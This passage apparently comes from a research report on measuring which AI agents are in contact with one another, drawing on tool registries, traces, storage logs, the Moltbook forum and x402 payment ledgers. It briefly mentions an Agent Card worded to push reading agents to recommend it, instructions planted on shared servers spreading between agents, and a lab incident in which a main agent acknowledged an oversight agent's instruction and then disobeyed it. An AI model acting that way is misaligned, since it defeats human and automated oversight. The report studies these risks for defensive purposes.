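Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, searched GitHub in June 2026 for 24 variants of the protocol's name and found 148,919 distinct repositories. They kept the 33,319 that contained code, had recent activity and met at least one of three thresholds: three stars, three contributors or 50 commits. Requiring all three thresholds would have left 3,703. Many of the 33,319 repositories are applications that use MCP, so the figure is not a count of tool servers.

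The resulting counts differ by a factor of more than eight:

| Study | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | June–July 2025 | Servers in six registries, including npm | 67,057 |
| Guo and colleagues | July–September 2025 | Servers in six marketplaces, after merging and filtering | 8,060 |
| Stein | To February 2026 | Starred servers on GitHub and Smithery that describe their tools | 19,388 |
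| Chidambaram and colleagues | June 2026 | GitHub repositories related to MCP, after filtering | 33,319 |
| Kraishan | August 2026 | Servers in the official registry | 21,643 |
| Afsar | 22 August 2026 | Servers in the official registry | 24,135 |

Growth explains little of the two largest differences. Li and Gao's total is more than eight times that of Guo and colleagues, although both teams worked in the summer of 2025 and shared four of their six sources. Li and Gao included MCP Store, which listed more than 20,000 servers, and they may have counted servers more than once if multiple registries listed them.

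By contrast, the two counts of the official registry probably differ because they were taken at different times. The registry had 16,548 servers on 14 July and then gained about 195 a day, so it would have reached Kraishan's figure around 9 August.

Filters change which kinds of server remain, as well as how many. The median server in Kraishan's data has one star, and Stein's rule of at least one star would exclude the 7,156 that have none. That probably matters little for a list of the most popular servers, but it would distort an estimate of how many servers have only a few users. A low star count doesn't prove low use, since a company's agents can rely on a server that none of its staff has starred.

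### Agent Cards advertise agents

Some agents have their own public listings. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in April 2025, lets agents from different organisations give each other work. An organisation can list its agent by publishing an Agent Card, a file at a standard location on its website that gives the agent's name, skills and address. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

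This is a count of public advertisements, so the number of agents could be far higher. The scan could not find cards on companies' internal networks, and it probably missed those on subdomains because it checked registered domains. It also rejected any card that lacked one of the eight fields that version 1.0 of the protocol requires, which may have excluded cards written for earlier versions. Most agents have no reason to publish a card. The office's email agent, for example, doesn't take work from strangers.

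A published card is also not evidence of contact, because other agents may never read it. Even a visit to the card does not establish contact, because an agent that wants to delegate a task fetches and reads several candidates' cards before deciding which candidate to call, if any. If it fetches ten cards and calls one agent, the websites will log ten visits, nine of which led to no exchange between agents.

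The text on a card can influence the agent that reads it. One of the 310 cards contained the claim that its agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain tasks. Under the definition used for the office, this counts as contact only if an agent wrote the card, and a scan can't determine whether one did.

The protocol does not prescribe how agents find one another's Agent Cards, so no central record shows which agents looked up which others. A user may type in the address, for example. Blockchain registries also list agents, and payment records there can sometimes show whether anyone deals with a listed agent, but an Agent Card has no such record attached.

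### Using a popularity ranking

Researchers can use these sources to rank tool servers by popularity, which gives a list of candidate shared resources. The ranking is reliable only where the gaps are large, because downloads per agent could easily differ by a factor of a hundred between two servers, depending on how their users install them. A server with 10 million downloads very probably has more users than one with 10,000, but it may well have fewer than one with 5 million.

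The ranking is most useful for choosing which servers to study closely. Because downloads are so concentrated, a researcher could examine the top 13 servers on npm and the top 13 on PyPI by hand and record whether each connects to a service that stores text, whether other customers' agents can read that text, and which company holds the logs. Servers that run only online need a separate list, based on Smithery's use counts or on figures from their operators, because a download ranking leaves them out.

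Rankings of this kind don't show which agents use which servers. Suppose 1,000 agents use each of two ticket servers. The same 1,000 agents may use both, or 2,000 agents may use one each. An instruction planted on one server can reach the other's users through shared agents only in the first case, but the published totals are the same in both. Further assumptions can narrow the range of possible degrees, but only records that connect particular agents to particular servers can distinguish the two cases.

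## Building the graph from an organisation's own logs

An organisation that runs its own agents can often get a record of which agent called which other agent or tool, which public totals lack. Much of this is already in its traces, which engineers keep to find out why a request was slow or failed. Traces usually miss contact through documents and inboxes, so the organisation also needs logs from its storage systems.

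### What a trace contains

A trace is the record of all the steps that serve one request, and each step is a span. Every span carries the trace's identifier, and every span except the first also carries the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. When one program calls another, it sends the trace's identifier and its current span's identifier with the request. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the trace identifier to a parcel's tracking number, which lets someone reconstruct the parcel's route through separate depots.

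OpenTelemetry is an open standard for telemetry. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* labels a call to an agent "invoke_agent" and a tool call "execute_tool". A span can also carry the agent's name, identifier and version, an identifier for the conversation, and one for any data source the agent used. Another field can show whether the called agent is a remote service or runs inside the same program as its caller, which helps an analyst separate deployed agents from short-lived helpers.

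Many of the fields in these logs can be missing. A span must include the agent's name only if one is available, and it omits the text of messages unless someone turns on recording, because that text is likely to contain personal data. A trace can therefore show that one agent called another without showing what either wrote. This is enough to draw a link between them in the graph, but not to check whether a phrase from one agent appeared in another's input.

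Missing agent names can distort the graph. In a guide for developers, the monitoring company Honeycomb recommends that the calling agent record the invoke_agent span and that the called agent record its own steps under its own name. Honeycomb's display labels unnamed agents "Unknown", so an analyst who built a graph from these labels would merge them all into one node, which could look like a hub.

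The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, which had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to the software vendor TrueFoundry. Two teams that follow the conventions may therefore use different fields if they set up recording at different times.

### From spans to links

Suppose that the office from the earlier example has added a testing agent, which runs the repaired software and reports whether it works. On a Tuesday morning the email agent adds a batch of bug reports to the shared document. In the afternoon the coding agent reads the document, repairs a bug and asks the testing agent to check the repair. The test fails, so the coding agent tries again and calls the testing agent a second time. The afternoon's trace looks like this:

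| Span | Parent | Agent name on the span | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | coding-agent | Start the afternoon's work |
| 2 | 1 | coding-agent | execute_tool: read the shared document |
| 3 | 1 | coding-agent | invoke_agent: call testing-agent |
| 4 | 3 | tester-v2 | execute_tool: run the tests |
| 5 | 1 | coding-agent | invoke_agent: call testing-agent |
| 6 | 5 | tester-v2 | execute_tool: run the tests |

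The email agent's morning work has a trace of its own, because a different request started it.

The office first collects all traces from its chosen time window and converts them to one format. This can take work even inside a single company. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) drew on four Microsoft 365 workloads. Two had a usable counter of conversation turns, one had an empty counter, and the fourth logged tool and session events instead of model calls.

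Next the office works out which names belong to the same agent. The testing agent appears as "testing-agent" when the coding agent calls it and as "tester-v2" in its own spans, so a program that matched agents by name would count it as two. The office needs a table that maps each name, version and service account to its deployment.

The opposite error is to treat many agents as one because they share an account. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of cloud agents' work on GitHub, 98.8% of the 554,496 workflow runs are under the account name of GitHub's Copilot coding agent. A graph with one node per account would put almost all of these runs in a single node.

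The office can then turn parent and child spans into links. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) gives an exact rule for ordinary software services. The rule links the service on each parent span to the service on its child span, leaves out infrastructure spans, and merges duplicates across all traces. Applied to agents, it gives a link from the coding agent to the testing agent at spans 3 and 4, and again at spans 5 and 6. In every other parent-child pair, both spans belong to the same agent. If infrastructure such as a message router sat between the two agents, the office would have to skip its span and link the nearest agents on either side.

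These links show which agent called which, but this can differ from whose text reached whom. *GRADE* (2026) points out that a trace records which agent acted and how control moved, but not what each step relied on. When the coding agent calls the testing agent, it sends instructions and receives test results. Each call that returns an answer should therefore add a second link, from the called agent back to the caller. Without this link, the graph would omit the route by which a corrupted testing agent could mislead the coding agent.

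Merging repeated contacts leaves one link in each direction, each with weight 2. The office should also keep the time and channel of each contact. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in companies' multi-agent systems, uses a graph of this kind, with agents, tools and documents as nodes and a time and channel recorded for every interaction.

At this point the email agent has no contacts. Span 2 shows that the coding agent read the document, but the trace does not show who wrote it.

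### Adding contacts through documents and inboxes

The missing contact is in the document host's log:

| Time | Account | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | mail-bot | Write to the shared document |
| 14:01 | coding-agent | Read the shared document |
| 16:30 | coding-agent | Write to the shared document |

After matching "mail-bot" to the email agent, the office compares each read with earlier writes to the same document. It adds a link from the writer to the reader if they are different agents and the writer's text was still in the document at the time of the read. The write at 9:05 and the read at 14:01 give a link from the email agent to the coding agent. The write at 16:30 gives no link yet, because nobody has read the document since.

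The coding agent now has two contacts, and the email and testing agents have one each. The mean degree is 4/3 and the second moment is 2, whereas the trace alone gives 2/3 for both. Leaving out the document therefore halves the mean but cuts the second moment by two thirds, because the coding agent, which has the most contacts, is one of the agents that lose a contact.

The join is harder in real systems, partly because of how documents are named. OpenTelemetry recommends that the data source field hold the AI system's own identifier for the source, which may differ from the storage system's. An analyst may therefore need another lookup table to match spans to storage events.

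A storage log, like a public website's, may also show a person as the writer if the agent uses that person's account. Google Cloud's agent platform addresses this by logging both the agent's identity and the person it acted for, and an administrator can filter for events that agents initiated. With records like these, an analyst could include the office's agents without counting everyone who opens the document.

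If a log records changes but not reads, it shows only possible contacts. Even a logged read doesn't prove that the whole text reached the model, because software may pass on just the first page or the results of a search. If a write and a read are seconds apart on machines whose clocks disagree, the log can show them in the wrong order.

Where a log lists actions but not the links between them, software can try to infer the links. *AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs which tool calls depended on earlier ones from chronological logs, but has no benchmark with known answers for measuring the reconstruction's accuracy. An organisation that records message text could run its own check by putting a unique, harmless phrase in a document, finding which agents' inputs later contain it, and comparing those agents with the readers that the join predicts.

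Inboxes work the same way as documents, with one event when an agent leaves a message and another when an agent opens it. When many agents write to one document, the bipartite graph of agents and documents is again safer to store, because in an agent-to-agent graph, one read of a document with lines from 200 other agents creates 200 links.

### Where traces break

An agent that records nothing still appears in its caller's invoke_agent span. If the testing agent recorded nothing, spans 4 and 6 would be missing, but the office could recover the link from the name in spans 3 and 5. It couldn't recover anything the testing agent did next, such as calling a fourth agent, so the loss is worst for unrecorded agents that pass work on.

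An organisation needs to be able to link its agents' records as well as collect them. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that all record their model and tool calls with OpenTelemetry, but each agent writes to its own log, so following a request from one agent to another means joining the logs. Passing the trace identifiers with each call between agents would let the organisation follow requests directly.

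Identifiers also get lost inside large systems. If a program puts a task in a queue without the trace identifier, the program that picks it up still does the work but starts a new trace. At the video platform that Dang and colleagues studied, 673 of 1,133 services (59.4%) had at least one such break in July 2025. That is the share of services with a break, not the share of links that were missing. These are ordinary software services, but agents that hand each other work through queues face the same problem.

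A trace without a parent may be complete. When Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 calls that appeared to have no parent, 53.3% had no user request behind them or were separate by design, and only 15.6% had lost their connection to a request. Most of the others came from mismatched settings or lifetimes. Attaching each orphan to the most recent plausible caller would therefore create many false links. Some work also has several parents, such as when the coding agent repairs bugs from three customers' requests in one batch.

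Tracing is harder when an agent uses a tool run by another company. The Model Context Protocol has standard names for trace identifiers in its message metadata, but the software at both ends has to support them. According to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, version 2 of the protocol's official Python package passes the identifiers on automatically, while version 1 needs patches to the package's internals. Even if the identifiers arrive, the tool operator's spans stay in its own logs, so the office can't follow a ticket any further unless the two companies share their logs.

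Many organisations also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If the office keeps one trace in ten at random, it will lose 90% of the links that occur in a single trace but almost none of those that occur in hundreds, so the graph will show mostly routine work. The office can avoid this by extracting the links from every trace before it deletes any, and a list of links takes far less space than the traces.

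### Observing agents from outside

An organisation can monitor an agent from outside, without changing the agent. *ExecWeave* (2026) describes an earlier system that uses eBPF, a way of running small monitoring programs inside the Linux operating system, to observe both an agent's traffic with its model and its effects on the machine. Such a system could detect file access by agents that have no tracing of their own, but only on machines the organisation controls.

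A traffic matrix is simpler. It is a table with a row for each sender and a column for each receiver, and each entry counts the messages from one to the other. Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner (2026), in *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring*, record failed messages in the same entry by using complex numbers:

A(i, j) = v + u√−1

In each entry v + u√−1, v is the number of messages from agent i that reached agent j, and u is the number that failed. For example, 12 + 3√−1 means that 12 messages arrived and 3 did not. An agent's out-degree is the number of other agents for which v is above zero in its row, and its in-degree is the same count in its column. Failed messages don't count as contact because their text never arrived.

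Tsoukatos and colleagues record messages in two matrices, one for the original sender and final receiver of each message and one for every hop along the way. They tested these in a simulation where a central agent sent others to explore a map. When the agents could only reach nearby agents and had to relay messages, the first matrix still showed the central agent exchanging messages with each explorer, while the second also showed traffic between explorers. The first matrix is the right measure of contact if relays forward messages without reading them, but if a language model reads and rewrites each message before passing it on, every hop is a contact and the second matrix is the right one.

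The method doesn't require knowing how the agents work internally, so it suits organisations with agents from many vendors. But Tsoukatos and colleagues have tested it only in simulation, with agents that followed simple rules. On a real network, several agents may share one machine and one address, and the matrix would show them as a single agent. A shared document would also appear as traffic between each agent and the storage server, so the office would still need the storage log to find out which agent read whose text.

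### Google's view of agent relationships

Google Cloud's agent platform can automatically graph the links between a customer's agents, and between those agents and MCP servers, as described in *View agent relationships*. The platform derives the links from aggregated trace data, so customers must first set up OpenTelemetry recording, and any break in their traces leaves a gap in the graph.

The view includes only agents that run on one of several Google products. Agents on Google Kubernetes Engine appear only if the customer also adds them to Google's registry. Models, most tools and the agents built into Google Workspace do not appear. The view can combine several of a customer's projects, but only within the same organisation.

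The most serious gap for a contact study is that the graph shows no links to MCP servers that a customer has added to the registry, because Google's system classifies them as shared resources. The graph does show links to servers that belong to a single application. Outside servers appear only if they are in the registry, so they seem to be either missing from the graph or shown without links.

This rule removes the servers most likely to be hubs. Suppose 40 agents each have a private server and all read and write tickets on one shared server. The graph would show the 40 links to private servers, none of which puts two agents in contact. It would omit the 40 links to the ticket server, which could put all 780 pairs of agents in contact. The mean number of contacts through servers would appear to be 0 when it could be as high as 39.

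The rule may make the diagram easier to read, since a server with links to everything clutters it. The customer's traces should still contain the calls to the ticket server, so an analyst could rebuild the links from those. A researcher who received only an exported graph could not tell that a server without links was busy.

### What deployed systems show

The largest set of published figures comes from Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Its *State of AI Engineering* analyses telemetry from more than a thousand customers, much of it from March 2026. It reports that 59% of requests to agentic applications made a single service call and 18% made three or more. It concludes that most agents are still "monolithic", meaning that one service does nearly everything.

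It isn't clear what Datadog counted. The main text refers to service calls, but the note on methods describes "the number of LLM calls that an application makes to a service". If these are calls to a language model, Datadog would count three service calls for an agent that called its model three times, and the figures would not measure contact with other agents. The analysis also leaves out applications that made no service calls.

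Even if the figures did count distinct services, they would not bound the second moment. The remaining 23% of requests must have made two calls. If the top 18% made exactly three each, the mean is 1.59 and the second moment is 3.13. If 17% made three and 1% made 100, the mean is 2.56 and the second moment is about 103. Both cases are consistent with what Datadog published. The figures are also per request, so an agent that calls a different agent in each of 1,000 requests would look as isolated as one that calls the same agent every time.

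Datadog acknowledges that its customers use cloud services more than most companies and tend to be serious about software infrastructure. Contact counts from its data could be too high, because companies with complicated systems have more reason to buy monitoring, or too low, because a broken trace looks like two shorter requests. Coding agents on employees' laptops may not appear at all, because the data cover production services that send Datadog their telemetry.

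A survey gives a less detailed picture but doesn't depend on one vendor's software. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in use or in pilot trials. Of these systems, 92.5% served people and about 8% served other software. Pan and colleagues collected the responses from July to October 2025 and say the sample probably skews towards their own professional networks.

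The 8% is a poor measure of how many agents are in contact with others. All of the office's customers are people, but its email agent still passes text to the coding agent through the document. A system that serves people may also contain several agents that call one another. The survey does suggest that few systems deployed in 2025 had other companies' software as their main users.

Detailed records of small systems show contacts between agents that the large datasets miss. In the university laboratory that Cuadros and Maiga describe, the main agent delegated work to three of the four specialist agents, and a timer started the fourth. Even complete traces would probably show only those three contacts and leave the fourth specialist and the oversight agent unconnected. But the main and oversight agents wrote to each other through inbox files. The head of the laboratory received a notification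 of each message and passed it on, which could take hours or a day.

In one of those messages, the oversight agent told the main agent not to install a piece of software. The main agent acknowledged the instruction, then disobeyed it about six hours later. A trace of either agent's work would not show this contact, although it is central to understanding the incident. An analyst could find it by joining writes and reads of the inbox files, if the join allowed a gap of at least a day.

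MSR Research's *Operating a 34-Agent Organization* (2026) counts messages directly. Its system logged more than 190 completed messages between agents over 16 days, and every one involved at least one of two hubs. Lumen, which turns the operator's instructions into messages, is a hub by degree, having written to more than 15 agents. Helio, the orchestrator, is a hub by number of messages. It received 35 and sent 24, but the breakdown shows only three senders and two recipients, which gives it a degree of 5.

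Lumen also doesn't appear in the table of messages sent by each team, so a graph limited to the listed teams could leave out the agent with the most contacts. The 11 agents on two of the teams received no messages because their work started on a schedule. They may still have had contact with others through the system's 604-item knowledge base, which the study doesn't count as communication. If all 34 agents could read and write to it, it could connect 561 pairs, but the study includes no record of who read which item.

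The study is a self-published account of one organisation, and its listed authors include Quantum, which is also the name of one of the agents. The organisation's messages may be unusually centralised, since the study attributes the pattern to how operators use the system. An organisation with the same kind of database could produce a better estimate by logging each read of the knowledge base and adding those contacts to the message graph.

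## Collecting interactions from public forums and payment ledgers

Outsiders rarely see an organisation's logs, but some agents interact in public. A forum shows which account replied to which, and a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers, shows which wallet paid which. Researchers can therefore map links between individual participants without asking anyone for data. Identifying the participants is much harder, because a person or a simple script, rather than a language-model agent, may run an account or wallet, and one operator can run thousands.

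### Crawling Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. It launched on 28 January 2026, and Meta later acquired it. Agents use an API to post in topic communities called submolts, comment and vote. In principle, humans can only observe.

A crawl, meaning an automated collection of public data, turns the forum into a contact graph in three steps:

1. Request the list of posts, page by page, until no new ones appear.
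2. Request the comments on each post.
3. For each comment, draw a link from its author to the account it answers, and merge repeated links.

Links built from comments point in the opposite direction to the flow of the original post. If agent B comments on agent A's post, the graph has an arrow from B to A. But the comment is evidence that A's post reached B, and A may never read the comment. An analyst who wants to know who can influence whom should reverse the arrows.

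Five studies built graphs of this kind from the forum's first two weeks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covered the first three and a half days. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) used every post that could be reached on the morning of 2 February. *A Comparative Analysis of Social Network Topology in Reddit and Moltbook* (Zhu, Tyson and Hui, 2026) had by far the most data. These three studies counted replies to comments as well as comments on posts. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) linked commenters only to post authors.

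In the table, reciprocity is the share of links that have a matching link in the opposite direction. Links per account is the number of links divided by the number of nodes, which equals both the mean in-degree and the mean out-degree.

| Study | Data covered | Nodes | Links | A link runs from a commenter to | Links per account | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 5,981 | 70,145 | Author of the post or comment answered | 11.7 | 19.7% |
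| Hou and Ji | To 2 February | 17,417 | 161,320 | Author of the post or comment answered | 9.3 | "Suppressed"; no figure |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 14,067 | 109,032 | Author of the post only | 7.8 | 0.95% |
| Li | 27 January to early February | 22,620 | 68,207 | Author of the post only | 3.0 | 1.09% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 27 January–10 February | 39,557 | 697,688 | Author of the post or comment answered | 17.6 | 13.6% |

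The abstract of the last study gives 33,577 nodes, but its published average of 17.6 links fits only the 39,557 in its main text.

For one forum in overlapping weeks, the mean number of contacts ranges from 3.0 to 17.6, and reciprocity differs by a factor of about 20.

The means also hide a large imbalance between writing and reading. Holtz found a median in-degree of 6 and a median out-degree of 1, and Zhu and colleagues found 6 and 0. With the arrows reversed, the typical account's text visibly reached six others, but the typical account visibly read text from at most one other. A few very active commenters did most of the visible reading.

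Much of the reading can't be observed, because an agent that reads a post without commenting leaves no record, and the API gives vote totals without the voters' names. A comment can also come from a script that never showed the post to a language model. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates and that seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages.

### Why the crawls disagree

The link definition explains most of the gap in reciprocity. Suppose agent A writes a post, B comments on it, and A answers B's comment. If replies to comments count, the graph has a link in each direction. Counting only comments on posts leaves out A's answer, so the graph has only the link from B to A unless A also comments on one of B's posts.

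Price and colleagues' data omit replies to comments because the part of the API they used returned only top-level comments. Holtz's figures suggest that these missing replies are numerous enough to matter. Holtz's reply network has about 6,900 mutual pairs, and the data contain about 8,000 replies to comments, enough to produce most of those pairs.

The definition of a link affects comparisons with people. Li describes reciprocity on Moltbook as 23 times lower than in typical human social networks, but this compares a graph that omits replies to comments with published figures for human networks with other kinds of link. Zhu and colleagues applied one definition to both Moltbook and Reddit and found reciprocity of 13.6% and 31.0% respectively, a 2.3-fold difference.

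Differences in dataset size have more to do with coverage. Price and colleagues collected 20,040 posts up to 8 February, whereas Li had 91,792 by about the same date and Zhu and colleagues had 420,259 two days later. Price and colleagues warn that the API may have skipped posts during busy periods, and they treat their data as representing the forum's visible active core. Their crawl also returned no comments for 1,006 of the 18,553 posts that supposedly had them.

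Li used the same definition as Price and colleagues and had more than twice as many comments, yet Li's graph has fewer links. This discrepancy remains unexplained. Either the same pairs of accounts recur far more often in Li's comments, or Li's graph leaves out many of the comments.

The most damaging crawl limit is a cap on comments. In the crawl by Price and colleagues, the API returned at most 100 comments per post, and requesting later pages of a busy post could return the same comments again. If 1,000 different accounts comment on an agent's only post, the crawl records an in-degree of 100 instead of 1,000. The agent's squared degree, which is used to calculate the second moment, is then 10,000 instead of 1,000,000. The cap doesn't affect an agent whose only post attracts 40 comments.

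Like any capped record, the crawl therefore loses the most links at the hubs. Prolific commenters also lose links, because some of their comments on popular posts are missing. Price and colleagues suspect that the cap partly explains a bend at around 580 in their distribution of comments per account. The bend could mislead anyone fitting a curve to the tail. Holtz's cap of 1,000 comments per post affected only a few posts.

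Missing names can create a false hub. In Price and colleagues' data, 2,842 comments and 16 posts had authors the crawler could not identify, so it labelled them all "unknown". The 16 posts alone had about 2 million upvotes. The researchers excluded the label from their graphs because it would have looked like a single very popular agent.

### Counting shared membership as contact

Price and colleagues also built a graph that links two agents if both have posted in the same submolt. It has 10,191 agents and 31,995,740 links, so by this definition the average agent has about 6,280 contacts, or 62% of all the other agents.

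Almost all of these links come from m/general, the general-interest submolt, which was by far the largest. A single submolt with 8,000 posters would produce about 32 million links. Most agents posted in only one submolt. When the researchers dropped every submolt with more than 100 members, 804 agents and 3,368 links remained, or about 8 contacts per agent. The choice of which submolts to include can therefore change the average number of contacts per agent from 8 to 6,280.

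The larger figure is implausible as a count of who read whom. Half of the accounts in the crawl were visibly active for less than two and a half minutes, which leaves little time to read posts by thousands of others. An account can also post in a community without reading it, so shared membership at best identifies possible contacts.

To keep m/general from outweighing every other submolt, Price and colleagues weighted each link between two agents by adding 1/(n − 1) for every submolt they shared, where n is the number of agents that posted there. Sharing a five-member submolt adds 1/4, while sharing one with 8,000 members adds 1/7,999. These weights are sensible for finding clusters of agents, but they are a convention that isn't based on data about what agents read, so their sum does not estimate the number of contacts. The bipartite record of agents and submolts has only 12,039 links and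 requires none of these choices.

A thread is a better unit than a whole community. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) groups each post's author with everyone who commented on it within the same hour. The average group had 9.93 accounts. Counting every pair in a group as a contact probably still overcounts, since ten accounts make 45 pairs. The commenters have presumably seen the post, but there is little sign that they read one another's comments. In Holtz's data, 93.5% of comments got no reply.

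### Who runs the accounts

The number of registered accounts on Moltbook is a very poor measure of the number of agents. In early February the forum claimed 1.5 million agents. According to Li, the security company Wiz found the forum's database unprotected and learned that about 17,000 people owned all of these accounts, roughly 88 each. Anyone could register more accounts with a simple loop. The exposed system also let people post as any agent.

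Li tried to separate agents that run by themselves from accounts that a person prompts. OpenClaw, the software behind many Moltbook agents, wakes an agent at set intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent that nobody interferes with should post fairly regularly. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. A low value means even gaps. The results for the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts were:

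| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Probably autonomous | 26.5% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 36.7% |
| Above 1.0 | Probably prompted by a person | 36.8% |

These accounts make up about a third of the 22,020 in the data, because the rest posted too rarely to classify. A person who posts through a timed script would also look autonomous.

The forum's 44-hour shutdown around the start of February could also cause agents to be misclassified. If an agent had ten gaps of exactly four hours between posts and one of 44 hours, its coefficient would be about 1.5, and it would count as human-prompted unless the analyst first removed the shutdown from the data. The same gap could weaken Li's main check on the method, which is that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing. Li attributes this to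 people having to log their agents back in by hand, with those who were paying attention doing so first. That may well be right, but the shutdown gap would make the returning accounts look irregular anyway.

There is stronger evidence that single operators run several prominent accounts. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those Li collected, and posted nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four. If so, a graph with accounts as nodes would show this one operator as four hubs.

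Lu and colleagues looked for coordinated accounts in a larger dataset, using four warning signs: an extreme number of posts, several posts less than a second apart, nearly identical text, and more than ten accounts posting in a thread within five seconds. Of 174,458 accounts, 66.1% showed at least one sign, 37.0% showed at least two, and only 32 accounts showed three. The share of accounts counted as suspicious therefore depends heavily on how many signs the analyst requires. The researchers manually checked 200 flagged accounts and judged that 94% were correctly flagged. Still, a badly configured agent acting independently could easily repeat itself or post in bursts, and so be mistaken for a coordinated one.

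A contact study should not necessarily delete flagged accounts, because other agents can read what they write. A better approach is to compute the degree distribution with and without them, and to merge accounts where there is good evidence of a common operator. It is unclear how much difference deletion makes on Moltbook. Lu and colleagues report in their main text that removing flagged accounts cut the average group size from 9.93 to 5.54, but their methods section gives an average of 5.21 before any removal.

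### How long contacts last

Contacts on Moltbook form and end quickly. Zhu and colleagues measured how long posts took to produce links between accounts. The median time was about 47 seconds for a post's first link, about three minutes for half of its links, and just under two hours for its last. On Reddit the last link took 6.7 hours.

Accounts also come and go quickly. In the crawl by Price and colleagues, 46.3% of accounts posted or commented exactly once. The densities of the daily graphs imply about 2 to 6 links per account, compared with 7.8 for the whole period. Even on the busiest day, only 5,780 of the 14,067 accounts appeared.

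Hubs are short-lived. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, built a separate graph for each day and ranked accounts with PageRank, a score that gives more weight to attention from prominent accounts. Fewer than ten accounts stood out on any one day, and they changed from day to day. An account that looks like a hub in a two-week graph may have been one only briefly. Daily graphs are therefore more useful for studying how a harmful instruction spreads, because a hub that is no longer active can't pass the instruction on.

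Contact can continue after commenting stops, though. An agent that searches the forum in June can read a post from January without leaving a public record.

### Larger and later datasets

Later datasets cover a longer period but not clearly more of the forum. Lu and colleagues used one that runs from January to March 2026 and has 2.36 million posts and 3.16 million comments. Its 174,458 accounts are about 11% of the 1.6 million registered at the time, and the rest have no posts or comments in the data.

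Zhu and colleagues had collected about 2.55 million comments and replies by 10 February, or 6 per post. The longer dataset has only 1.3 per post. Either commenting fell sharply after the first two weeks or the longer dataset is missing many comments, and researchers measuring contact would need to know which. Lu and colleagues also state that 93.5% of posts get no replies. That figure matches the share of comments without replies in Holtz's data, but 94.6% of the posts in that data did get a comment.

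*MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for detecting coordinated agents, covers 30 days of the forum but contains only 57,465 posts, about a seventh of the number Zhu and colleagues found in two weeks. The most active 1% of its 11,874 agents account for 29% of all engagement but only 10% to 12% of degree, depending on how the graph is built. Activity counts can therefore make contacts look more concentrated than they are.

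By May, collection had become difficult. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) planned to download 10,000 posts for *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, but limits on API requests left them with 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. They report an average degree of 4.164 and a density of 0.011. Density is the average degree divided by the number of other nodes, so their graph must have had only about 380 agents. The low average degree could reflect a quieter forum or a small sample.

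### Payments between wallets

Payment ledgers have no comment caps or missing pages. The main source is x402, a protocol that lets software pay for individual requests, such as one query to a data service. A payment works like this:

1. The buyer's software requests something that costs money.
2. The seller's server answers with the web's "Payment Required" code, number 402, along with a price and a wallet address.
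3. The buyer's software signs an authorisation to transfer the money, usually in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar.
4. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the authorisation to a blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The blockchain permanently records the payer, the recipient, the amount and the time.

The researcher has to identify the payer from the signature, because the sender of the transaction is the facilitator. A graph built from senders would connect nearly everyone to a few intermediaries that only forward payments.

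*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.64 million completed payments over 30 days ending in early August 2026 on Base, the blockchain that both studies below concentrate on. The payments went from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers and averaged 5.5 cents. Buyers made a mean of 689 payments each, but their mean degree, the number of different sellers each buyer paid, could be anywhere from 5 to 689. It would be 5 if each seller had only one buyer, and 689 if every payment a buyer made went to a different seller.

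*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou et al., 2026) counts the pairs of payer and recipient from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. In that period, 491,587 wallets made 136.7 million payments to 116,781 recipients, but these formed only 718,668 distinct pairs. The average payer made 278 payments to about 1.5 recipients. Using payments per wallet as a measure of degree would therefore overstate it by a factor of almost 200.

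Payers outnumber recipients by four to one in this dataset, whereas Jin and colleagues found five sellers for every buyer. They studied a 30-day period that began after this longer dataset ended, and they used a shorter list of facilitators. A change in one operator's behaviour could also have reversed the ratio, since Ling and colleagues found that most of the large swings in volume came from particular operators starting or stopping a campaign. Neither ratio reliably indicates how many customers a typical seller has.

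It is also uncertain which payments belong to x402. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer authorised in this way, so a count based on the form of the transfer is an upper bound. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers with a known facilitator. This removed 2.5% of the transfers but 94% of the money, which suggests that the excluded transfers were mostly of a very different kind.

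### Payments that link an operator to itself

Most of the remaining payments do not connect independent parties. Ling and colleagues traced where wallets got their money and where recipients sent it, then sorted the payments into three groups:

- 21.2% were fictitious. The wallet paid itself, or the money circulated in a closed group of wallets and never left.
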